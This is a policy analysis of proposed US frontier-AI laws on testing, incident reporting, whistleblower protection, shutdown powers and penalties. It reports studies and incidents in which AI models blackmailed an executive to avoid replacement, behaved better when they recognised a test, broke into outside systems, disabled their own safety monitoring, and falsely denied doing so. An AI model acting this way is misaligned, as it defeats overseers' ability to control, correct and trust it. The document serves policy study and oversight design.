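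Assignment also gives officials a power they could misuse. An administration could send a lenient assessor to a company it favored and a hostile one to a company it disliked. Random assignment from a pool of licensed IVOs would reduce that risk. Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, favors a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition could improve the methods, but it could also reward the least demanding IVOs if developers choose their own. The bill would have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, report every year on the IVO market and its independence. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* took this as a sign that the drafters had learned from finance.

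### Testing by the government

Congress could instead have government staff test the models, as Senators Hawley and Blumenthal propose in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials that could include code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the testing program, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

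The Energy Department's national laboratories have nuclear weapons specialists and experience with classified work that few private assessors could match. Developers could not choose a friendlier tester or refuse to cooperate without breaking the law. When the senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, they wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

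Developers would have to take part in the program to deploy their models lawfully, but the bill does not make release depend on the test results. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) observed that the bill gives the Energy Department no regulatory oversight of developers, but considered it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of its compulsory disclosure and fines. The department would send Congress detailed recommendations for federal oversight each year, so the program could supply evidence for a stricter law. The bill provides no new money, so the 90-day deadline looks optimistic.

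The government's existing tests are voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, which says the center's agreements with developers cover evaluations before and after release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That record weakens the argument that the government cannot test frontier models. But CAISI calls the changes developers make in response "voluntary product improvements", and its count does not measure how often they made any.

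CAISI is also vulnerable to policy changes because Commerce can redirect it without asking Congress. In April 2026, Commerce dropped its choice for CAISI director, Burns, a researcher who had recently worked at Anthropic, and picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) noted that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models, but Commerce said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

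Two proposals would give the center a basis in statute. A House Science Committee text (2026) would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A June predecessor of the FRONTIER Act, summarized in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, would have kept the center's guidelines voluntary.

| Check | Who sets the standard | Who chooses the tester | Does a bad result block release? |
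|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | The developer, above a federal minimum | The developer | No |
| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | Congress in general terms; each IVO's licensed plan in detail | The developer in the July text; the government in Trahan's revision | Not by itself; the Secretary can issue an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
| Hawley–Blumenthal program | Energy Department | Energy Department | No, but refusing to take part does |
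| CAISI testing | CAISI | The developer agrees to CAISI's involvement | No |

### What tests can and cannot show

Testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as writing working attack code, much more reliably than it can show that the model lacks one. An evaluator who finds nothing dangerous may have used poor prompts, run out of time or tested a model that recognized it was being tested.

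In 2025, models were already fairly good at recognizing tests. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from evaluations and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task, which is the kind of test that matters most for loss of control.

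Test results may be misleading if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The scenario was contrived, and the comparison is only a correlation because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written.

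Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing cause and effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. When they then altered the model's written reasoning, it acted covertly less often if the reasoning mentioned a test than if it did not. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested, which a regulator could not have learned from the two percentages alone.

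The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. The report was a review of existing research, but it drew on experts from many countries.

Tests can also exaggerate what a model can do. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real programming tasks. The model passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but when reviewers read a sample of its work, none of it was ready to use. Models have since become far more capable. Because an automatic score and a human judgment of the same work can differ widely, a law should not let developers choose the more favorable one.

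How much evaluators learn also depends on how much time they have. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups had been given only days to test new models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The industry has released models faster since then, which makes a minimum testing period more valuable and more expensive.

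Even with good access, an evaluator can only advise. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found so much strategic deception in an early version of Opus 4 that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic worked on the model further and released a later version. The case shows the value of outside testing, because the evaluator found a serious fault and the company published the finding, but Anthropic alone decided whether the repairs were good enough.

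### Cost, leaks and immature methods

The fees would be affordable for the developers that have to pay them. A very large developer spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so an IVO fee of $50 million a year would be at most 1.5% of that spending. If Congress made developers wait for a favorable assessment, the delay would be a much more serious problem than the fees. A company that waited a month could lose its lead over its rivals, including foreign ones. The July text avoids this delay, but it lets a company release a model before anyone has assessed it.

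Giving outsiders access to a model also creates more places from which someone could steal it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill carries the greater risk because the government could end up holding the weights of every leading American model. Evaluators can do most of their work on the developer's premises and computers, which the FRONTIER Act allows. The act also exempts IVO reports held by the government from public records requests. But if security rules keep auditors from taking notes, they will struggle to defend a critical report. Congress could let evaluators keep their notes and test results while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

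Testing can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the incident, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsors the bill, sought to add language on containing models. A law that requires more tests of dangerous capabilities especially needs such a provision, which should cover outside evaluators as well as developers.

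The hardest objection to answer is that the assessment methods are not ready. If a model can behave well because it recognizes a test, federal licensing of IVOs could give the public more confidence in an assessment than it deserves. Supporters of the bill can reply that IVOs must keep their methods up to date or risk losing their licenses, and that guaranteed demand for assessments would fund better methods. Both replies have some force, but neither makes the favorable results that models get today more reliable.

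Congress could allow for this by treating good and bad results differently. A test that reveals a dangerous capability would be enough to require a correction before release. A clean result would allow the release, but the developer would still have to monitor the model afterwards, and the result alone would not protect the developer from lawsuits. IVOs would also have to report how often a model appeared to recognize that it was being tested, so that officials could judge how much weight to give a clean result.

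## Reporting of incidents and protection of whistleblowers

Because testing misses some dangers, the government also needs a way to learn what models do once they are in use. In July 2026, outsiders had to rely on the victim of the break-in, Hugging Face, which published its account five days before OpenAI did, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A statute could require the developer to report first, but it would have to define an incident, set a deadline and specify when it starts to run, name who receives the report, determine what is made public, and penalize failure to report.

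### The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or unauthorized copying or modification of them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

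A developer would have to report an incident to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

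The report could contain very little. It must give the incident's date, explain why the incident qualifies and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary may require more by regulation but does not have to. The developer can amend its report, but the bill does not require updates. The bill's ban on knowingly false statements covers only the reports that accompany new models, although a general federal statute makes it a crime to lie to an agency.

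The public would learn very little. Starting in January 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information. There are so few frontier developers that any detail specific enough to be useful might also identify the company.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that withheld a report for 80 days past the deadline could owe $80 million, which is less than 1% of what a very large developer spends on AI over three years. The developer would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation.

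### Deadlines and when they start

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares the two best-known state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with the federal bills and the European Union's code of practice. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires incident reports without undue delay.

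| Rule | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under Secretary; law enforcement in urgent cases |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Secretary of Commerce |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases |
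| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | European Commission's AI Office |

When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter more than how many days it allows. Suppose an agent breaks into an outside system on 1 June, and an engineer first reads the log on 20 June and sees at once that the company must report it. The report would be due on 23 June under the FRONTIER Act or New York's law, 25 June under the EU code, 27 June under the AI Incident Reporting Act and 5 July under California's law. The 19 days before anyone read the log don't count toward any of these deadlines, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report.

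Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would cover incidents that a developer should have known about. It would also extend reporting to near misses, incidents involving critical infrastructure, and deception of developers. The July text already covers some deception, so that last change would matter most if it removed the requirement to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer can nearly always argue that a single lie by a model did not do so.

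### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate reporting bill in June 2026. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that Moran thought a standalone bill would have a better chance of bipartisan support. Two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, joined him in August, according to PRIA's tracking page for the bill, *AI Incident Reporting Act*. In November, Jacobs and two colleagues, one Republican and one Democrat, released an outline for a much broader safety law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

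The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has no compute threshold. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to designate the covered models and developers, based on capability or other criteria, so the department could include efficient models that the FRONTIER Act would miss.

Besides incidents, the bill would require a developer to report that a model could materially help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, even if nobody had used it that way. The developer would also have to report a model that sped up AI research without being prompted, if this could have serious implications for security. It would have to report attempts to steal model weights if they had a credible chance of success.

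The bill's near-miss clause applies when serious harm was likely and only luck, or someone other than the developer, prevented it. If an AI agent obtained the password to a water utility's control system while the system happened to be offline, the developer would have to report it. If the developer's own monitoring had stopped the agent, the clause would not apply. The government would then have to rely on the bill's other clauses to learn how often developers' safeguards were the last thing preventing harm.

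Moran's bill gives the Secretary of Commerce power to subpoena witnesses and records, and sets penalties of up to $2 million a day. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable investigative power, so officials who receive a two-line report could not demand the logs behind it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) found a similar problem in state laws, which require reports but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. Moran's bill does not require developers to preserve evidence either. Congress could require them to keep the logs and the exact version of the model from the moment they discover an incident.

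An investigating body would also need a basis in statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration created in 2022 under an executive order, produced a detailed study of a break-in at Microsoft without subpoena power. The Trump administration dissolved the board in January 2025, while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon attack on telephone companies.

Congress would find out much sooner under Moran's bill, which would give Commerce 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and certain committee chairs of a report involving an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Those chairs will be Democrats from January 2027, so a Republican administration would have to tell the opposition about these emergencies.

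### How the rules would apply to the incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

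Under the July text, OpenAI would have had to report the breach if it amounted to loss of control, which is likely if the agent acted outside its instructions. If the company had known in June, the report would have been due by early July. Trahan's revision would also cover the breach if OpenAI had missed signs it should have noticed. It might also apply if the breach counts as an incident involving critical infrastructure, which depends on whether that includes foreign systems. But reports under the July text would go to American officials, and no one would have to tell the victim, so Australia might still not have found out until September.

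California's law would not have required a report, because it covers loss of control only when that causes death or bodily injury. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Anthropic's four break-ins are harder to classify. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems they broke into were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

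The deception clause would therefore not apply. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads "loss of control" as covering any escape from a test environment, so Anthropic would have to report each break-in within 72 hours of learning of it. But the July text does not define the phrase, and Anthropic could argue that its staff had asked for attacks and that the network settings were at fault. It would also not have to report an incident involving a model below the compute threshold, and according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below it. The near-miss clause in Trahan's revision should make a report more likely, though smaller models would still be exempt if the compute threshold stays. California would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt.

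Moran's bill excludes behavior that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, unless the behavior indicates what the model would do in real use. These models attacked real companies, so Anthropic would struggle to rely on that exception. A report would have been due within seven days if Commerce had designated the models.

OpenAI disclosed the third set of incidents in October. Its agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). OpenAI suggested the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

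A company that considers such behavior benign could conclude that it does not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and that the July text's deception clause therefore does not apply. If the clause did apply, the company would have 72 hours to report. California's deception clause is almost identical and does not require an injury, so OpenAI could have had to report the false denial there within 15 days, unless it judged that the denial did not show such a risk. Trahan's revision should cover the denial more clearly. The other case, in which the agent weakened the monitoring but did not lie about it, might count only as a near miss or as loss of control.

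Congress could remove much of this doubt by defining loss of control as any case in which a model enters, changes or disables a system without authorization. All of these incidents would then count, whatever the developer thought about why the model acted.

### Why reports depend on insiders

In each of these cases, the developer would decide first whether the law required a report. An outside victim may notice a break-in, but usually only employees can tell that an agent has switched off a monitor or that managers have decided to call an incident harmless. Some employees have spoken publicly. Giella reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Resigning in public draws attention to a general danger, but an employee who reports a particular incident this way has to give up their job.

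Any member of the public, including a company's employees, can use the FRONTIER Act's reporting channel, but the July text does nothing to stop a company from firing employees who do. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public, so a company could fire an engineer for contradicting its account in a report that the Under Secretary never reviewed.

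The June draft had a whistleblower title that covered the whole industry, gave employees rights they could not sign away and had no expiry date. The sponsors left it out in July. *Congress moves at tech pace* argued that they could restore it with a four-line amendment.

Congress could also model whistleblower protections on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in 2025 with senators from both parties. Obernolte and Lieu introduced the House version. The bill would protect employees and contractors who warn their managers, federal officials or Congress about a breach of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department did not decide within 180 days, go to court. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and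 an employment contract could not waive these rights.

The law must protect people who warn about danger, because much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Current and former employees of several developers made this point in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, which argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity. Contracts can also silence people. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing OpenAI employees risked losing vested equity if they criticized the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

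California already protects some frontier AI employees, mainly those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who found evidence of such a risk by accident would not qualify. Developers reasonably worry that broader protection could excuse leaks of valuable code. Grassley's bill limits that risk by protecting only disclosures to managers and officials, so it would not cover an employee who posted model weights online.

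### Too many reports, leaked secrets and lawsuits

A broad definition of an incident could produce more trivial reports than officials can review. Moran's bill covers any behavior that shows a model attempting to circumvent safeguards, however minor. If a model ran a million tasks a day and did this in one of every 100,000, its developer would have to report 3,650 incidents a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the sorting of incident reports among the early decisions that will shape how California carries out its own law. Congress could require prompt reports of serious incidents and monthly summaries of minor ones. A voluntary program proposed in the House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would help by creating common definitions and a national database of AI flaws.

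Officials would also have to be careful about treating fewer reports as good news. A developer under pressure to report fewer incidents could train its models to stop trying to escape, or it could inadvertently train them to try only when they are unlikely to be caught.

Keeping incident reports secret is a fair concern because they can describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where the federal cybersecurity agency kept security information on chemical plants. The July text limits access to officials who need the information and does not require the first report to explain how to repeat an attack. Moran's bill exempts reports from public records laws. But permanent secrecy would stop other companies and researchers from learning from an incident, so Congress could require publication of a short account once the developer has fixed the problem.

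Companies may also fear that an honest report will become evidence against them. Moran's bill would keep reports out of civil and criminal cases against the developer, while allowing claims based on independent evidence. Congress gave similar protection to reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022. Aviation shows why this can work. Pilots send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA rather than the regulator, which generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days.

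Moran's protection would also bar federal, state and local governments from using a report to regulate the developer that submitted it, except to respond to a risk or enforce the reporting duty. If ten reports showed that a common safeguard did not work, Commerce could act against the danger, but the companies could argue that it could not use their reports to write a permanent rule for them. Congress could keep the protection in court and drop this limit on regulation.

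Confidential reports to the government also do little to warn other developers, who may use the same test software. Developers may hesitate to share information directly with each other because antitrust law prohibits some agreements between competitors. H.R. 9914, introduced in July 2026, would establish how antitrust law applies when companies share information about frontier model risks. It has five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

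Developers who share purely technical warnings probably face little antitrust risk under current law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It would be much riskier for two developers to agree to delay their models until they had fixed a shared flaw. The delay could prevent harm, but it would look like competitors agreeing to restrict supply. Developers can already ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but this can take months. H.R. 9914 would be most useful if it let developers get an answer within days and kept prices and customers out of their discussions.

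## Powers to order corrections or stop a model, and penalties

An official who learns of a dangerous model needs the legal power to act. Regulators usually begin with mild measures and turn to harsher ones if a company resists or the danger grows. The table shows which bills would authorize each step. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is so far only an outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) and Don Beyer released in November.

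| Step | Effect | Bills that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Compels testimony, records or access to a model | AI Kill Switch Act and AI Incident Reporting Act (subpoenas); Hawley–Blumenthal bill (code, weights, training data) |
| Corrective order | Makes the developer fix a fault while the model stays in use | Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act, after an incident |
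| Civil penalty | Costs the developer money for each day of a breach | All of the above; SAFE AI Act, with no amounts yet |
| Court injunction | Adds the threat of contempt of court | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act |
| Emergency suspension | Stops all or part of a model's use | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act; SAFE AI Act |

The bills differ on who can impose a fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general has to sue for one. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could impose one itself after a hearing, which is quicker but legally riskier. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks penalties for fraud, and a developer could claim the same right.

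### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use. To do so, the Secretary must find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and put the facts and reasons in writing. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can act without the Under Secretary's agreement. An order can apply only to certain users, for example, or only until the developer adds a particular safeguard.

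The process starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there is no time. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March:

- The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
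- The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order.
- A final order issued that day would last 90 days, until 14 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time and no limit on the number of renewals.

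Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims. After that, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

The trigger needs better drafting. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm that is only foreseeable. Read literally, this covers a present risk of harm that could be years away. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the harm to be close. Rep. Sara Jacobs has described the SAFE AI Act's trigger as "a serious and immediate danger", according to her office. That wording is clearer about timing, but she has yet to turn her outline into a bill.

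### Corrective orders

The July text gives the government few options between a fine and a suspension. A court could order a developer to publish a missing report, but not to make a correction that an IVO had recommended. An emergency order must describe any fix that would end the danger, so Commerce could demand a fix only when it could also stop the model. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticized the text for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events.

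Trahan's revision provides corrective orders for the cases in between, such as when OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring. Nobody died, and the model did not need to come off the market. A corrective order could give a company two weeks to block its agents' access to the monitoring software. The power would add something only if officials could use it before a catastrophe was imminent, for example when a developer has failed to repair a serious fault. Officials might choose a poor technical remedy, so the order should specify the result and leave the method to the developer.

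### Shutdown mandates

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down entirely. Homeland Security would write the rules within 90 days, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The department would also have to consider the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure, and milder measures such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

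The department could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A covered incident is one in which a model:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- conceals a capability, intention or action from monitoring;
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

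The developer would also have to preserve the model's weights and logs, and the department would verify compliance, if necessary by inspecting the site. The developer could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, or petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

These triggers are lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but they still require that something has already gone wrong. They also exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran introduced the bill shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers the break-in because its agents were being tested at the time. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so the government could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to the bill. The bill also covers only companies that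 offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which could leave out a model that its developer uses only internally.

Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also have required a means of shutdown. In September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anadolu Agency reported in *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* that Paul feared Congress would kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology. Bolt (2026) agreed with Paul in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. One objection defeats such a request, so the outcome does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

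### Whether the penalties would deter

A developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier has revenue of just over $5 billion in 36 months, or about $4.6 million a day. The act's ordinary maximum penalty of $1 million a day is 22% of that daily revenue. Its penalty for defying an emergency order, $10 million a day, is 2.2 times daily revenue, and the AI Kill Switch Act's $20 million penalty is 4.4 times.

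A company deciding whether to break the law would compare the expected fine with what it would gain. If *V* is the value of releasing a model early, *p* the chance of a fine, *F* the daily fine and *d* the number of days it applies, the company gains by breaking the law when *V* is greater than *p* × *F* × *d*.

Suppose a new model raises revenue by 20% and the developer releases it 30 days early by skipping a required step. A developer at the bottom of the top tier, with $139 million in monthly revenue, would gain about $28 million. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue would gain $500 million. The table compares those gains with the maximum fine for one continuing violation.

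| Penalty | Maximum for 30 days | Relative to a $28 million gain | Relative to a $500 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breach | $30 million | 1.1 times | 6% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary breach | $60 million | 2.2 times | 12% |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of emergency order | $300 million | 11 times | 60% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, breach of emergency order | $600 million | 22 times | 1.2 times |

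Even the smaller developer would profit from a violation under the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty unless it was almost certain to pay the maximum. For the larger one, $30 million would be a minor expense. The example somewhat overstates the gain because it ignores the cost of serving customers, and it also leaves out the damage to the company's reputation. The government could also penalize several violations at once.

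Emergency orders have stronger enforcement than the table shows. A person who willfully violates one could go to prison for up to 10 years, a penalty that executives cannot pass on to shareholders. The Attorney General could also get an injunction without proving irreparable harm, which is usually required.

The ordinary penalties are the weak part. A fine based on revenue would rise as the companies grow. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $30 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $900 million.

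### Which agency should hold the powers

| Regulator | Expertise | Main powers in the bills | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Tests models through CAISI; runs export controls | Framework rules, IVO licensing, emergency orders | Promotes American companies and exports |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons specialists, supercomputers, classified research | Compulsory testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Its laboratories use AI in their own research |
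| Homeland Security | Cyberattacks and critical infrastructure | Subpoenas, shutdown orders, fines | Uses AI in policing and border control |
| New office | Would have to recruit its staff | Whatever Congress grants | Need not promote the industry, but might hire heavily from it |

The Department of Homeland Security understands the damage a rogue AI agent could do to a power grid, but its cybersecurity agency, CISA, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The June executive order gave CISA a role in helping agencies obtain security tools, possibly including frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). CISA could therefore have to shut down a model it had helped other agencies adopt.

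Commerce is the most practical choice for routine supervision because it already tests frontier models through CAISI. In June, a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have little independence from a department that exists to promote business. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it gave the Atomic Energy Commission's jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power to separate agencies.

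A separate AI agency would avoid that conflict but would need time to hire experts. A 2024 Senate bill, published on GovInfo, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing. Warner's proposed board would be part of the Commerce Department, and he has promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

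### Objections to shutdown powers

Bill Gates thinks the debate over kill switches misunderstands the technology. In a television interview quoted by Giella, he said that models cannot yet seize computers on their own and resist being turned off. The break-ins of 2026 are consistent with his claim, since the companies could still turn off their models. But the break-ins also showed that agents can enter outside computers and tamper with monitoring, so it seems sensible to build and test a shutdown system while models can still be turned off. Gates prefers mandatory monitoring, but that would also need someone with the power to act on an alarm.

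FindLaw had the opposite worry, that nobody may be able to shut down a system that has already escaped its constraints. A shutdown switch would be most useful earlier, when a company still controls the computers but has to find and stop thousands of copies of an agent quickly. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Bureau of AI asked whether anyone had ever tested the shutdown procedures these proposals assume. Regular drills would test them and show which hospitals or utilities could not manage without the model.

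No order can recall a model whose weights are public. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped them break it, but not strangers running their own copies. In August, Lieu argued that advanced closed-weight models were already carrying out unauthorized hacks (Office of Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If an open-weight model did the same, the government could only help potential victims defend themselves. The time to act on such a model is before its weights are published, and the FRONTIER Act would allow that because its powers cover development and internal use.

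A President could also use these powers to punish a company for its politics, though the government can already restrict models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the controls temporarily blocked access to the new models.

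The FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of improvisation by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days. An official could still restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as espionage. To challenge the restriction, the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the official's actual reason.

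The provisional order is the easiest to abuse because it can last 45 days without ordinary court review, the official who issues it also decides the appeal, and the bill requires publication only of final orders. Losing 45 days of revenue would cost a developer that barely qualifies for the top tier about $205 million. Congress could let a judge review the evidence in private within a week, which would protect the company without forcing officials to wait before stopping a dangerous model. None of these safeguards would help if a President declined to use the powers at all.

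### Licensing before release, or a pause

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to release a dangerous model with the company that profits from it. The government has to show that a model is dangerous before issuing an emergency order, whereas a licensing system would require the developer to show that the model is safe enough, as makers of drugs and aircraft already do. Licensing would also have the government act before anyone could download an open-weight model.

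Support for stricter rules comes from both the left and the right. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for binding standards set by the government and more examination of models before deployment, including internal deployment. They did not ask for licenses by name. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Department to recommend licensing requirements based on its test results, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

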